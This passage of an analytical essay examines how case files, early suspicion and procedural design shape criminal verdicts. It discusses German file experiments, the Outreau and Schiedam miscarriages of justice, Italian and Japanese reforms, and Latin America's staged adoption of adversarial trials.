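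Boudreau and McCubbins compare the fines to the penalty for perjury and the checks to cross-examination. They conclude that critics of adversarial procedure should strengthen these safeguards instead of switching to an inquisitorial system. But the researchers knew the correct answers, so they could fine every lie and correct every false statement. A cross-examiner usually doesn't know the truth and can only cast doubt on a witness. Fines also deter only witnesses who know they are lying. The pedestrian who has come to believe, after an interview with the prosecutor, that the light was red has no reason to fear a perjury charge.

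The experiment had no inquisitorial version. A judge who questions the witnesses himself can also warn them about perjury and check what they say, so the results are better evidence for penalties and checks than for partisan advocates.

The most encouraging result for defenders of advocates comes from the versions in which the experts exchanged reasons. The experts always contradicted each other, and the one with an incentive to lie always lied, yet the solvers did much better than they had with competition alone. This is probably because checking someone else's reasoning on a maths question is easier than finding the answer. The listener can verify a step in a correct explanation and can often spot a mistake in a false one.

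This may apply to some legal evidence, such as a calculation of speed from skid marks, if the expert explains it simply enough. It applies less well to the pedestrian's memory of the traffic light, because jurors cannot check any reason she gives. An expert explained the flaws in the research to Levett and Kovera's jurors, but this didn't make them more discerning. That may be because, unlike the maths students, they could not test the reasons for themselves.

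### Whether the evidence decides most cases anyway

Studies of real juries, however, suggest that counsel's influence may be limited. Devine and colleagues (2009), in *Strength of Evidence, Extraevidentiary Influence, and the Liberation Hypothesis*, collected questionnaires from people who had taken part in criminal jury trials. The strength of the evidence was closely related to the verdict, and factors that should have been irrelevant mattered mainly when the prosecution's case was not strong. This fits Kalven and Zeisel's idea that evenly balanced evidence frees jurors to follow their sentiments. If evidence usually decides the case, a clever order of witnesses or an impressive expert will change few verdicts.

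This is compatible with the random-assignment studies. Suppose that in 80 of 100 cases the evidence is so clear that any competent lawyer would get the same result, and that a better lawyer changes the outcome in a fifth of the other 20. The gap between good and ordinary lawyers is then 4 cases in 100, about the same as in San Francisco. The evidence is by far the best predictor of the outcome, but the choice of lawyer matters a great deal to a defendant whose case is close.

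The reply also has a weakness in how researchers measure the strength of the evidence. They usually ask the judge, the lawyers or the jurors who sat through the trial. By then the lawyers have chosen the witnesses, prepared them, put them in order and cross-examined the other side's. If the defence never looked for the witness who saw the van, everyone in the courtroom will rate the prosecution's evidence as strong, and the verdict will match the rating. Pennington and Hastie's experiment suggests that even presenting the same facts in a different order can change how strong they seem. A lawyer's influence on the verdict may therefore appear in these studies as the influence of the evidence.

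Studies of jury trials also miss the stage at which most of the Las Vegas and Texas lawyers affected the outcome. A defendant never reaches a jury if his lawyer gets the charge dropped or reduced, or persuades him to accept a poor plea bargain. To separate the lawyer's effect from that of the evidence, researchers would need outsiders to rate the evidence in the police file before any defence lawyer had worked on the case, and then compare how cases with the same rating ended.

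## Confirmation bias in investigating judges and the effect of the case file

In many inquisitorial systems, the trial judge reads the police file before the hearing. Fuller predicted that a judge without advocates would settle on a theory of the case too early. The file gives the judge a theory written by people who already suspect the defendant.

### How a suspicion becomes a file

Suppose a police officer arrives at the fatal crash, sees a young driver and long skid marks, and suspects speeding. She measures the marks, asks the witnesses how fast the car was going and checks whether the driver has earlier fines. Each step is sensible, but nobody asks whether anything blocked the view of the crossing, so the parked van never enters the file. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to seek, notice and trust evidence that fits what one already believes, and it doesn't require dishonesty.

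When the prosecutor brings charges, a German court opens a trial only if it considers a conviction likely. The judges who make this decision usually go on to try the case, which the criminal law professor Bernd Schünemann regards as the Achilles heel of the German system. Schünemann (2013) argues in *Vom Tempel zum Marktplatz* that the police and prosecutors compile the file without any control by the defence, and that the judge adopts their accusation as his own view when he declares a conviction likely. In Schünemann's account, the judge then overrates evidence that supports the accusation during the hearing, and underrates or fails to notice evidence against it.

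Schünemann calls this the inertia or perseverance effect. He explains it by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when a new fact contradicts something they believe. Deciding that a witness is unreliable relieves the discomfort with less effort than rethinking the whole case.

The drafters of the German code recognised the problem in the 1870s and barred the judge who had reported on the file for the opening decision from sitting at the trial, but an emergency decree abolished this rule in 1924. The option of cross-examination was another safeguard. Schünemann thinks prosecutors never asked for it because they could count on the presiding judge to question witnesses as the prosecutors wanted.

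Even a judge who feels no discomfort can count the same evidence twice. Suppose he starts out thinking it 50 per cent likely that the driver ran the light, and the pedestrian's statement that it was red is four times as likely if the driver ran it as if he didn't. After reading the statement in the file, the judge should put the probability at 80 per cent. If the pedestrian then repeats the statement in court and the judge treats it as new evidence, he reaches 94 per cent, although he has learned nothing. German judges are supposed to avoid this by deciding only on the basis of the hearing, but that requires them to put aside what they already think.

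### Experiments on reading the file

Schünemann and his colleagues tested the effect at the University of Mannheim in the 1980s. Barton (1993) summarises the experiments in *Der Zeitpunkt des Beweisantrages unter Berücksichtigung des Inertia-Effektes*, a lecture to defence lawyers on when they should ask the court to hear their evidence.

In one experiment, 45 participants acted as judges. Some read an incriminating investigation file, and the others read a file that pointed both ways. They all then read the same trial record, in which the evidence was evenly balanced. Those who had read the incriminating file convicted more often and felt more certain of their verdicts.

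In the second experiment, 34 trainee lawyers read the file and then the record of a trial. For one group, the record ended with a surprise defence witness who accused the main prosecution witnesses of lying and of plotting against the defendant. In that group 80 per cent convicted, compared with 68 per cent of the others. That group also found the prosecution witnesses significantly more credible.

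Barton calls this a boomerang effect and warns that defence lawyers can talk a judge into convicting. The verdicts are weak evidence for this. With 34 participants, the percentages are possible only if 12 of 15 convicted in the first group and 13 of 19 in the second, so two fewer convictions in the first group would have removed the gap. A judge who thinks a defendant has produced a lying witness may also reasonably become more suspicious of him. The experiment better supports the more modest conclusion that a late witness of doubtful reliability did not help the defence.

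In the third experiment, 35 practising judges and prosecutors worked through a long trial record on a computer. Some had received the complete investigation file a few days earlier. All the file readers convicted, a significantly higher rate than in the group without the file. A defence witness appeared near the end of this trial too. The file readers remembered his testimony less accurately than the others did, and attributed statements to him that he had never made.

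The convictions alone don't prove that the file misled anyone. Like the tavern brawl, the case had no right verdict, and those who read the file had more information than the others. The memory errors are harder to defend, because having more information doesn't justify misremembering what a witness said.

Barton notes that an earlier experiment by Schünemann failed, in Schünemann's own view, because the evidence was not balanced enough. The effect may therefore be small or absent when there are reliable documents or forensic evidence. Barton adds that in a court with several judges, usually only a minority have read the file, and lay judges normally haven't. But the professional judge who has read it also leads the questioning and the deliberation. Schünemann notes that practitioners believe lay judges usually end up agreeing with the professionals, though the secrecy of deliberations makes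 this hard to check.

He also cites court statistics from 2010, when German courts acquitted 27,816 of 854,590 defendants, or 3.25 per cent, which he considers uniquely low among Western democracies. This rate is weaker evidence about the effect of reading the case file than it seems, because the total includes many people whom courts convicted by written order without a trial, and prosecutors drop many weak cases before charging anyone. A low acquittal rate could come from careful prosecutors, biased judges or both.

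The experiments at Mannheim also varied whether the judge could question witnesses. Schunemann and Bandilla (1989), in *Perseverance in Courtroom Decisions*, concluded that judges process information most neutrally when they take an active role and know nothing about the case beforehand. German judges have read the file and American judges are mostly passive, so neither system meets both conditions. Japan has kept the file from the trial judge before the hearing since it reformed its procedure after the Second World War.

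Frankel would have doubted this combination, because he found that a judge who doesn't know the case asks poor questions. In the Mannheim experiments the researchers had prepared the record, so the participants did not have to discover that a van existed. An uninformed judge probably looks better in such a simulation than in a case where someone has to think to ask about the important facts.

### Choosing what to look for

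A case file can only be as balanced as the investigation that produced it. *Let's find the evidence* (Rassin, Eerland and Kuijpers, 2010) reports three studies in which participants read a case file and then chose further investigations, some of which might incriminate the suspect and others of which might clear him.

Participants chose more incriminating inquiries when the crime was more serious and when the evidence in the file was stronger. In the third study, those who chose more incriminating inquiries were also more likely to convict. But such inquiries rarely made up more than half of the choices, so participants had no general preference for proving guilt.

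The effect of seriousness is the more troubling of the two. When there is already strong evidence against a driver, looking for more may be a sensible way to settle the case. But a pedestrian's death doesn't make it more likely that this driver ran the light. If anything, a serious charge is a reason to check harder for an innocent explanation.

Professionals may also overlook how an alternative suspect can weaken the evidence. Suppose a witness saw a tall man get out of the driver's side of the car. This is good evidence against a tall defendant until the police learn that his equally tall brother was also in the car. In *Blindness to alternative scenarios in evidence evaluation*, Rassin (2010) gave a case to a mixed group of police officers, prosecutors and judges. They rated the evidence as equally incriminating whether or not they knew about an alternative suspect. University students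 in a second study did not show this blindness. Professional experience may therefore make people worse at this task, though a comparison between two separate studies is weak evidence for this.

Naming a suspect may bias an investigation. In 2009, the American law professor Barbara O'Brien published experiments in which participants read a mock police file, and some had to name a suspect partway through. Those participants were more likely than those who had not yet named anyone to interpret later evidence in ways that fitted their suspicion and to prefer inquiries aimed at that person. By contrast, stating a leaning made no difference in the theft experiments by Engel and colleagues. O'Brien's participants were acting as investigators and could choose inquiries, so an early commitment had more opportunity to affect the result.

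O'Brien also tested two remedies. Participants became less biased when they had to explain why their suspect might be innocent, but not when they had to name additional suspects. The first result agrees with the negotiation experiment in which people lost their bias after writing down the weaknesses of their own case. It agrees less well with the German and Dutch tests on experts, in which considering the arguments for both sides had little effect. Perhaps people need to argue against a view they have committed themselves to, since they can easily follow a general instruction to be balanced without changing their minds.

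### Judges with an earlier role in the case

A judge can also commit himself before the trial by ordering the defendant's detention. In Sweden, the same judge may then decide on guilt. Moa Lidén, Minna Gräns and Peter Juslin tested the effect on Swedish judges in a 2019 study and found that they were more likely to convict defendants they had detained themselves than defendants a colleague had detained.

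The legal news site Legal Cheek appears to describe this experiment in *How to hack a judge's brain with science*, and reports that judges who had denied bail themselves were almost three times more likely to convict. If that figure is a ratio of odds, as is common in statistical models, the conviction rates could be, for example, 60 and 35 per cent. Part of the gap could also come from selection, because judges who choose to detain a defendant already find the evidence strong, while those told about a colleague's decision include some who would have released him.

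The comparison still has an advantage over the Mannheim experiments. Both groups knew that a court had detained the defendant, so extra information cannot explain the difference between them, as it could for the judges who read the file in Mannheim. The comparison also suggests the simple remedy of having a different judge conduct the trial. This takes some extra time, because the second judge has to learn the case from the beginning, and small courts may not have a second judge nearby.

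The European Court of Human Rights has required a change of judge in some cases, though its test is whether the defendant has good reason to doubt the judge's impartiality. In *De Cubber v. Belgium* (1984), one of the three trial judges had earlier been the investigating judge in the same case. He had learned about the case through a largely secret inquiry, and the Court thought the defendant could reasonably fear that the judge had already made up his mind. It found a violation of the right to an impartial tribunal.

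*Hauschildt v. Denmark* (1989) concerned a judge who had repeatedly extended the defendant's detention. The Court held that such decisions do not by themselves disqualify a judge, because suspecting someone is different from finding him guilty. It still found a violation, because the Danish provision the judge had applied required a particularly strong suspicion, so the question he had already decided was very close to the one at trial. In *Morel v. France* (2000), the Court added that detailed knowledge of the file does not in itself mean that a judge is prejudiced.

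The experiments suggest that the Court draws the line in the wrong place, if its aim is to prevent bias. In Sweden an ordinary detention decision was apparently enough to affect the verdict, and in Mannheim reading the file was enough. But disqualifying every judge who had read the file would abolish judge-led questioning as Germany practises it, and a court that covers dozens of legal systems has good reason to avoid this.

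Appeal judges face a related problem, since they know how the first court decided. According to the publisher's description, Warmuth (2025), in *Die Entscheidungsfindung von Richtern*, ran an experiment with 136 judges and concluded that appeal judges may irrationally tend to confirm the first decision. The bias appeared in a case that turned on a disputed legal question, but not in a traffic accident case where the facts were in dispute. The second result qualifies the findings of the German file experiments by showing that judges do not automatically adopt every earlier view of the facts. Warmuth also proposes that appeal judges assess the case before they learn the first court's decision, similar to the blind marking of exams.

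### Outreau

Two well-known miscarriages of justice show how such errors can pass through a whole system. The first began in Outreau, a town in northern France, where in 2001 an investigating judge in his first post took over an inquiry into a couple who had abused their own children and others. The children, and later their mother, accused more and more people of taking part, including a priest, a bailiff and a taxi driver. Most of the accused spent long periods in prison awaiting trial, and one died there.

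Seventeen people stood trial in 2004. Four admitted abuse and thirteen denied it. During the trial the mother said she had invented the accusations against others, then partly took this back. The court acquitted seven of the thirteen and convicted six. In December 2005, an appeal court in Paris acquitted those six.

In 2006 a French National Assembly committee of inquiry criticised the way the judge had sought to confirm the accusations, for instance by having suspects confront several of their accusers together instead of one at a time. An accuser who hears another's account can adjust her own to match, so the judge lost his best chance of finding contradictions. The committee also criticised the prosecutors and the judges who reviewed the detentions. They had all worked from the same file, which probably looked more convincing as it grew longer.

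The abuse at the centre of the case was real, which made the error easier to make, because each true accusation gave the investigators a reason to believe the next one. The real abuse also complicates the case as a lesson about neutral investigators, because a judge who had dismissed the children's first statements would have left them with their abusers.

In 2007 France passed a reform that extended the recording of interviews with suspects in serious cases and provided for panels of three investigating judges in place of one. Parliament postponed the panels several times and abandoned them in 2016 before they were ever used. The two additional judges might have raised objections, but if all three had read the same file and talked only to each other, they might also have reassured one another.

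### The Schiedam park murder

In June 2000, someone killed a ten-year-old girl in a park in the Dutch town of Schiedam and badly injured her eleven-year-old friend. The boy survived by pretending to be dead. A passer-by helped him and called the police, who later learned that the man had previously made sexual advances to a boy. He confessed after long interrogations but soon withdrew his confession. Two courts convicted him, and the appeal court sentenced him to 18 years in prison and compulsory psychiatric treatment. In 2004, another man confessed, and his DNA matched traces from the scene.

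An official review led by Frits Posthumus, a senior prosecutor, reported in 2005 that the boy had described an attacker who did not resemble the passer-by, but the police doubted him and for a time treated him as a suspect. Traces from the scene contained DNA that did not belong to the passer-by. Scientists at the national forensic laboratory had told the prosecutors about their doubts, but the courts never received a full account of them.

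The investigators already had an explanation when they learned each fact that should have cleared the passer-by. The trial judges could not easily correct this, because Dutch judges rely heavily on the written file and question few witnesses themselves. A judge can find contradictions between statements by reading the file carefully, but cannot learn from it about a conversation that nobody wrote down.

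The Netherlands responded by changing investigations more than trials. The authorities introduced recorded interviews in serious cases, set up a committee to re-examine closed ones, and required large investigations to include someone whose job is to challenge the team's theory. The Dutch police also use the Scenario Reconstruction Method. *What happened and what proves you wrong?*, by Lenz, Zohrevand and colleagues, describes the method as shifting the focus from identifying a suspect to working out what could have happened from the available evidence.

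Both cases are good evidence that the mechanism can operate in real investigations, but they don't show how often it does. Nobody knows how many French or Dutch investigations with an early suspect ended correctly, and most wrong convictions never come to light. The people running the inquiries also knew the truth when they began, so the warning signs looked clearer to them than they had to the investigators. In both countries, many things went wrong together, including inexperience, public pressure and poor interviewing, and no one can separate their effects by studying one case.

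### Experts appointed by the court

Because the court or a public authority chooses the expert, inquisitorial systems largely avoid the allegiance to the hiring side that Murrie and colleagues found. But the expert may still learn the investigators' theory along with the evidence. A court could as easily as a lawyer write the kind of slanted appointment letter that biased the experts in Sauerland and colleagues' study.

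In Outreau, psychologists appointed during the inquiry judged the accusers credible, and their opinions helped to sustain the case. When a court relies on a single neutral expert, it has no other expert to compare him with. If he is wrong, a judge without scientific training is unlikely to notice, and the defence needs money and the court's cooperation to get a second opinion.

The forensic scientists in Schiedam had the opposite problem. They rightly saw that the DNA did not fit, but their doubts had to pass through the prosecutors to reach the judges. Under either procedure, a defence lawyer who could question the scientists directly, with his own expert suggesting questions, would have had a better chance of bringing out those doubts. But partisan experts offer little protection if jurors distrust good and bad science alike, as they did in Levett and Kovera's experiment. A practical compromise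 is to keep the expert neutral, withhold details he doesn't need, and send his full report to both sides as well as the court.

### The same bias in adversarial countries

Defenders of inquisitorial procedure can reply that none of this favours adversarial systems, because police and prosecutors in those systems also settle on suspects early. *Dissecting a Criminal Investigation* by Rossmo (2021) examines how investigations fail through a case from Canada, a common-law country. David Milgaard had a defence lawyer and a jury that had not read a police file, but was still convicted of murdering Gail Miller in Saskatoon. He spent over two decades in prison before DNA evidence cleared him.

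This reply is correct about the investigation. American and Canadian police also choose which inquiries to make, and their prosecutors, unlike German ones, are partisans at trial and so are open to the role-induced bias that Simon found in his assigned investigators. The defence can look for what the police missed, but a lawyer who has no money for an investigator, or never opens the prosecution's files, won't find the van either.

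The two procedures differ more in what happens to the bias afterwards. In an adversarial trial, jurors hear the investigators' theory as one side's case, after the lawyers' opening statements have prepared them for a dispute. In a German trial, the judge has already read the theory and declared a conviction likely, and then has to ask the questions that might refute it. The Mannheim results suggest that this makes close cases harder for the defence. But the German judge can see what the police did and order any investigation they left undone, while an American jury has to decide on the evidence the lawyers present.

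## What happened when Italy and Japan moved toward adversarial trials

The Mannheim experiments suggested that judges who have read the investigation file convict more readily. Italy and Japan both passed laws to keep most of the investigation file away from the trial court. But judges in both countries kept using many of the written statements, and it is hard to tell whether verdicts became more accurate.

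### Italy's two files

Until 1989, Italy had a mixed procedure on the French model. An investigating judge gathered the evidence, and the trial court heard the case in public but relied heavily on that judge's written record. Orlandi (2019), in *The Italian Path to Reform*, finds the origin of the alternative in a draft code that the lawyer Francesco Carnelutti and a group of younger colleagues wrote in the early 1960s. Under this draft, the police and prosecutors could use their findings only to write the charge and decide which witnesses to call. Carnelutti knew little about English or American courts and took the idea from Italian civil procedure.

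The code that took effect on 24 October 1989 adopted this separation by dividing the record into two files. The trial judge receives a thin one containing the charge, the physical evidence, and records of procedures nobody can repeat, such as a search or the measurement of skid marks before it rains. Everything else, including what witnesses told the police, stays in a second file that only the prosecutor and the defence can read.

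In the fatal crash case, the Italian judge would therefore not know what the pedestrian had told the police. The prosecutor would question her and the defence would cross-examine her. If she had told the police that the light was red but said in court that it was green, the prosecutor could confront her with the earlier statement. The court could use that statement only to decide whether to believe her, not as proof that the light was red.

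Much else stayed the same. Orlandi points out that prosecutors still belonged to the same profession as judges and still had to prosecute every well-founded case. Italy did not introduce a jury either, and he thinks its procedure is closer to Germany's than to America's. The code also let defendants accept a lighter sentence in return for a shortened trial, in which the judge decides from the investigation file, the kind of written record that the reform was meant to keep out.

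Orlandi doubts that the code would have passed without a scandal. In 1983, the police arrested Enzo Tortora, a popular television presenter, after two members of the Camorra, the Neapolitan mafia, accused him of dealing drugs for it. A court convicted him in 1985, and an appeal court cleared him a year later. Public anger at judges and prosecutors helped overcome decades of resistance to the reform.

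### The return of the written statements

In 1992, Italy's Constitutional Court undid much of the reform in three rulings. It let police officers testify about what witnesses had told them, let trial courts read the earlier statements of co-defendants who refused to answer questions, and let courts treat a witness's earlier statement as proof. The Court thought it unreasonable to stop a judge from using information that might reveal the truth. Parliament wrote these changes into the code the same year.

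The rulings came as a corruption investigation was destroying the governing parties, and the mafia murdered two well-known prosecutors in Sicily that summer. Mafia trials are the strongest argument for the Court's position, because a frightened witness may tell the police the truth and then lie in court. A rule that ignores his first account will then help guilty defendants.

But the police or the prosecutor had written that account after an interview without cross-examination. An accomplice could accuse someone in return for leniency, stay silent at the trial, and still have his accusation read out. Orlandi adds that under the old code an investigating judge had at least taken such statements, and could be expected to be more impartial than a prosecutor. For a few years, Italian defendants had neither a neutral investigator nor a reliable right to question their accusers.

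A 1997 law limited the use of co-defendants' statements, but the Constitutional Court struck it down the next year. Parliament then amended Article 111 of the Constitution in 1999. The article now requires the parties to take part in producing the evidence, and forbids a conviction based on statements by someone who has always chosen to avoid questioning by the defence. Exceptions apply when the defendant consents, the evidence cannot be reproduced in court, or a witness has been threatened or bribed. A 2001 statute changed the code to match, so the pedestrian's police statement could again be used only to judge whether to believe her.

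The rule on such statements therefore changed in 1989, 1992 and 2001. It is hard to isolate the rule's effect by comparing verdicts under each version, because the cases changed as well. If courts convicted more people after 1992, either the written statements or the wave of corruption and mafia prosecutions could be the reason.

### Slow trials and a failed referendum

*The Frustrated Turn to Adversarial Procedure in Italy*, an article on the 1988 code, calls the adversarial model "better in concept than in practice" and says that the courts need far more resources. Live testimony takes more time than reading a file. For decades, the time limit on prosecution kept running during the trial and appeals, so a guilty defendant could avoid conviction through delay. This is a failure of the procedure, even though no court has made a factual mistake.

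A 2022 reform tried to reduce the number of trials. A judge must now stop a case before trial if the evidence does not support a reasonable prediction of conviction. Previously, a case could go to trial if the evidence could sustain the accusation there. The change should raise the conviction rate at trial even if trial judges decide as before, because fewer doubtful cases will reach them.

In the latest proposal, Giorgia Meloni's government wanted to separate the careers of judges and prosecutors, give each profession its own governing council, and create a new disciplinary court. Swissinfo's *Italian voters spurn judiciary reform in referendum* quotes the constitutional lawyer Stefano Ceccanti, who supported the change because a prosecutor is as much a party to the case as the defence lawyer. Opponents feared that the reform would give the government more power over the courts.

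In March 2026, about 54 per cent of voters rejected the proposal, on a turnout of about 59 per cent. According to Hindustan Times' *Italian voters reject PM Meloni's reforms in referendum blow*, only a tiny minority of magistrates switch between judging and prosecuting, and critics said the reform ignored years-long trials and huge backlogs. Even if neither changes jobs, a judge may still trust a prosecutor too readily because they belong to the same profession. Nobody has measured how much this affects Italian verdicts.

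### Japan's empty file

Japan's post-war code, enacted in 1948 during the American occupation, went further than Italy's. *Trial Process*, published by UNAFEI, a United Nations institute in Tokyo that trains criminal justice officials, explains that the prosecutor sends the court a written charge and may not attach any evidence. The judge should therefore begin the trial knowing only the accusation.

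In practice, judges got the file a little later. Prosecutors write up what witnesses and suspects tell them, and the defence can agree to let the court read these documents instead of hearing the witness. When a witness contradicts an earlier statement to a prosecutor, the court can also admit the earlier statement if it finds that version more trustworthy. Hearings were often weeks apart, so judges had plenty of time to read the documents.

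Confessions were especially important. The police and prosecutors can hold a suspect for up to 23 days before charging him, and question him without his lawyer in the room. Many defendants stay in custody after they are charged. According to the Supreme Court's *司法行政文書開示通知書* (2022), a reply to a lawyer's request for records, 49,400 defendants whose first trials ended in 1984 had been in custody, and courts had released only 27 per cent of them on bail. A suspect who wants to go home therefore has a reason to say what his questioners want to hear, whether or not it is true.

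### The dispute over the conviction rate

In 1994, Japanese district courts convicted 49,598 of 49,643 defendants (99.9 per cent). Ramseyer and Rasmusen (2000), in *Why Is the Japanese Conviction Rate So High?*, point out that about 93 per cent of defendants did not contest the charge, much like Americans who plead guilty. The courts still convicted 98.8 per cent of the 3,648 who did contest it. By comparison, American federal courts convicted 77 per cent of the defendants who went to trial.

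Ramseyer and Rasmusen's explanation is that prosecutors bring only strong cases. Japan had few prosecutors, about one for every 700 non-traffic arrests a year, compared with one for every 480 among American state prosecutors. Japanese prosecutors charged only 17.5 per cent of those arrested under the Criminal Code, while American prosecutors charged roughly 42 per cent of those arrested for serious crimes. Even for murder, Japanese prosecutors charged 43 per cent of those arrested, compared with about 75 per cent in the United States.

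The sociologist David Johnson disagrees that Japanese prosecutors are overworked, because each brings few indictments. He stresses that an acquittal can damage a prosecutor's career. That risk would also lead prosecutors to drop doubtful cases, so the two explanations differ only about why they do so.

A more serious rival explanation is that judges are afraid to acquit. Japanese judges are career officials. A central office moves them between courts, and a posting to a small branch office is a setback. Ramseyer and Rasmusen followed 321 judges who had published opinions in criminal cases in 1976 or 1979. A typical judge who sat alone and acquitted someone spent about 1.4 more years in branch offices over the next decade than one who did not. In their 1998 draft, they concluded that judges faced "seriously biased incentives".

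The later version reached almost the opposite conclusion about the same judges. Ramseyer and Rasmusen looked at the reasons for the acquittals and found that the judges whose careers suffered had mostly ruled on a point of law, often in a politically charged case. Judges who decided that the prosecutor had charged the wrong person almost never suffered.

This is good evidence against a crude system of punishing every acquittal, but the sample is small and unusual. About 22 of its 317 single-judge opinions, or 7 per cent, were acquittals, compared with 0.09 per cent of all single-judge decisions in 1994, published or not. The study also can't detect judges who convicted in doubtful cases because they expected trouble if they acquitted.

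Critics of the system give more weight to the imbalance in the courtroom. In the interview *Harsh Judgment*, the legal scholar Muraoka says prosecutors use their authority at the expense of the defence, and that Japan lacks a genuine adversarial system. He also mentions prosecutors' broad discretion over cases, so he doesn't reject case selection as part of the explanation.

The conviction rate alone can't settle the dispute. Suppose two countries each try 1,000 people and convict 990. In the first, prosecutors charged 5 innocent people, and the judges acquitted all of them along with 5 guilty ones. In the second, prosecutors charged 60 innocent people, and the judges acquitted 10 of them. Both countries have a conviction rate of 99 per cent, but the second convicted 50 innocent people and the first convicted none.

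### Hakamada and the law on retrials

In 1966, someone killed a director of a miso company and three members of his family. Iwao Hakamada, a former boxer who worked for the company, confessed after nearly three weeks of interrogation but retracted his confession at trial. The court rejected 44 of his 45 written confessions but admitted the other, and sentenced him to death in 1968. The evidence also included bloodstained clothes found in a miso tank more than a year after the murders. One of the three judges, Norimichi Kumamoto, said in 2007 that he had believed Hakamada was innocent but his colleagues had outvoted him.

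In September 2024, a court acquitted Hakamada at a retrial and found that investigators had fabricated evidence, including the clothes and the surviving confession. He had been the world's longest-serving death-row prisoner. AFP's *Japan takes 'half step' toward fixing slow retrial system* (2026) reports that a judge ordered the retrial in 2014, but that prosecutors' repeated challenges delayed it for nine years.

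The case shows a gap in the selection argument. Ramseyer and Rasmusen expect prosecutors to try shocking crimes on weaker evidence than other crimes. Judges then have to catch any mistakes, but in 1968 the judges in this case convicted even though they had found almost all the confessions unusable.

Few other cases get this far. According to *1,218 Retrial Applications Concluded in Five Years and 7 Orders to Reopen* (Yokota, 2026), the seven orders made from 2019 to 2023 amount to 0.6 per cent of applications. In 2023, courts dismissed 121 applications solely because they did not meet the legal grounds for a retrial, and took evidence on the facts in only 6 of them. Many applicants are surely guilty, but with so few cases reopened, Japan's count of exonerations would be low even if many were innocent.

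Japan's parliament changed the retrial law in July 2026, for the first time since 1948. According to Jiji Press' *Japan Enacts Retrial System Revision Bill*, prosecutors may now appeal against a retrial order only if they have sufficient grounds, and courts can order them to hand over relevant and necessary evidence. But Jiji Press had reported the day before that applicants would not get a list of the evidence that prosecutors hold. The problem of private information therefore recurs, because a lawyer who doesn't know that a document exists will find it hard to argue that it is relevant.

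### Lay judges since 2009

In Japan, panels of three professional judges and six citizens have tried the most serious crimes, such as murder, since 2009. Defendants can't opt out, and UNAFEI estimates that these cases make up about 3 per cent of trials. Because citizens can't spend weeks studying documents between hearings, the courts had to change how they heard evidence.

The Supreme Court's *裁判員制度10年の総括報告書* (2019), a review of the lay judge system's first ten years, says that many people credit the lay judges with shifting the focus of trials from written statements to the hearing. Courts sit on consecutive days, hear more live witnesses and admit fewer documents. The Ministry of Justice's *Implementation status of lay judge system* reports that the average case in 2011 took 4.1 hearings. It took 8.9 months from start to finish, mostly because the judges and lawyers first had to settle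 the issues and the evidence in a series of pretrial meetings, which lasted 6.4 months on average.

Convictions remained the norm. *Japan Marks 10 Years Since Start of Lay Judge System* gives a guilty rate of 97 per cent in 12,081 trials up to March 2019. Some of the other trials may have ended without a verdict, so the acquittal rate could be below 3 per cent. In Ramseyer and Rasmusen's figures, the fairest earlier comparison is with three-judge panels, which tried the most serious crimes and acquitted in 1.2 per cent of cases in 1994. Any rise in acquittals was therefore small.

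Japan also had a jury from 1928 to 1943. According to Johnson's *Early Returns from Japan's New Criminal Trials*, it acquitted far more often than courts did before or since. Those jurors decided without judges in the room, which may have made them more independent. But defendants who chose a jury gave up their right to appeal, so those who did may have had unusually strong defences.

### Why national reforms are hard to learn from

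When a whole country changes its procedure on one day, no courts remain under the old rules for comparison. Researchers can compare the years before and after, but other things change over the same period. In May 2009, Japan began paying for lawyers for many more suspects on the day its lay-judge law took effect. A rise in acquittals could come from the citizens on the bench or from lawyers who reached suspects before they confessed.

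The mix of cases also changed. In 2008, Japanese courts finished cases against 2,208 defendants whose charges would have qualified for lay judges, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Trends in cases subject to Saiban-in trials* (2009). In 2010, the first full year of lay judge trials, they received only 1,797 such defendants, according to the Supreme Court's *裁判員裁判の実施状況について*. The two figures count cases at different stages, and serious crime may have been falling. But prosecutors may also have charged some suspects with lesser offences to avoid a lay panel. If they did so in their weaker cases, the remaining trials would end in conviction more often, whatever the lay judges thought.

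The other 97 per cent of trials are an imperfect comparison group. They involve less serious crimes, and the Supreme Court says that judges have begun to use methods from lay-judge trials in them too. If both groups improved, comparing them would understate the effect of the reform.

Taiwan is a recent case with the same difficulty. Since January 2023, panels of three professional judges and six citizens have tried intentional crimes that cause death. In these trials the prosecutor sends the court only the charge, while in ordinary criminal cases the judges still receive the whole file. Because Taiwan added citizens and withheld the file at the same time, a researcher who compared homicide verdicts before and after 2023 could not tell which change had caused even a clear difference, though less serious cases could help allow for other changes over the same years. Taiwan could have separated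 the two effects by first withholding the file from professional judges in some districts, much as several Latin American countries introduced their new procedures region by region.

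## What Latin America's staged reforms reveal

When a reform arrives region by region, researchers can compare regions that have it with regions that don't yet, a comparison they lacked for Italy, Japan and Taiwan. Langer's *Revolution in Latin American Criminal Procedure* (2007) counts 14 Latin American countries that had adopted new codes in 15 years, and Mexico followed in 2008. Several of these countries phased in the new procedure over a number of years.

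Magaloni and Rodriguez (2020), in *Institutionalized Police Brutality*, summarise Langer's account of the old codes, which went back to colonial times. The police and an investigating judge compiled a written file in secret, and the court reached its verdict mostly from that file. The same judge investigated, prosecuted and decided the case. Most of the new codes require an oral hearing between two opposing parties and let judges check what the police do during the investigation. Under the old codes, the pedestrian in the crash case might have spoken only to an official, whose typed summary the judge read. Under a new code, she testifies in court and the defence can question her.

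Mexico's old procedure gave judges a small role. Prosecutors ran the investigation, and according to *Fabricated justice* (Magaloni and Salmón, 2026), they often presided over the hearings too, while a secretary took notes for an absent judge. In 1961 the Supreme Court held that a suspect's statement to the prosecutor counted for more than a later one to the judge, because it was the "most spontaneous". The Mexican reform therefore replaced a file written by one side, so it provides little evidence about the neutral investigating judge whom Langbein admired.

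### Comparing early and late regions

Chile switched to adversarial procedure between 2000 and 2005, with the capital last. Colombia divided its judicial districts into four groups, each with about a quarter of the population, and switched them in turn between 2005 and 2008. Mexican states and districts switched on dozens of different dates up to June 2016.

Suppose researchers ask prisoners in two regions whether the police tortured them. Region A switched to adversarial procedure in 2010 and region B in 2012. The percentages, which are invented, show the share who said yes.

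| | Arrested in 2009 | Arrested in 2011 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region A | 60% | 45% | −15 points |
| Region B | 50% | 42% | −8 points |

Torture fell by 15 points in region A after the reform, but it also fell by 8 points in region B, which still had the old procedure. A national scandal or better police training may have caused the fall in region B. Subtracting the second change from the first leaves 7 points as the estimated effect of the reform. Region A's higher initial level of torture is not a problem, because the method compares changes, not levels.

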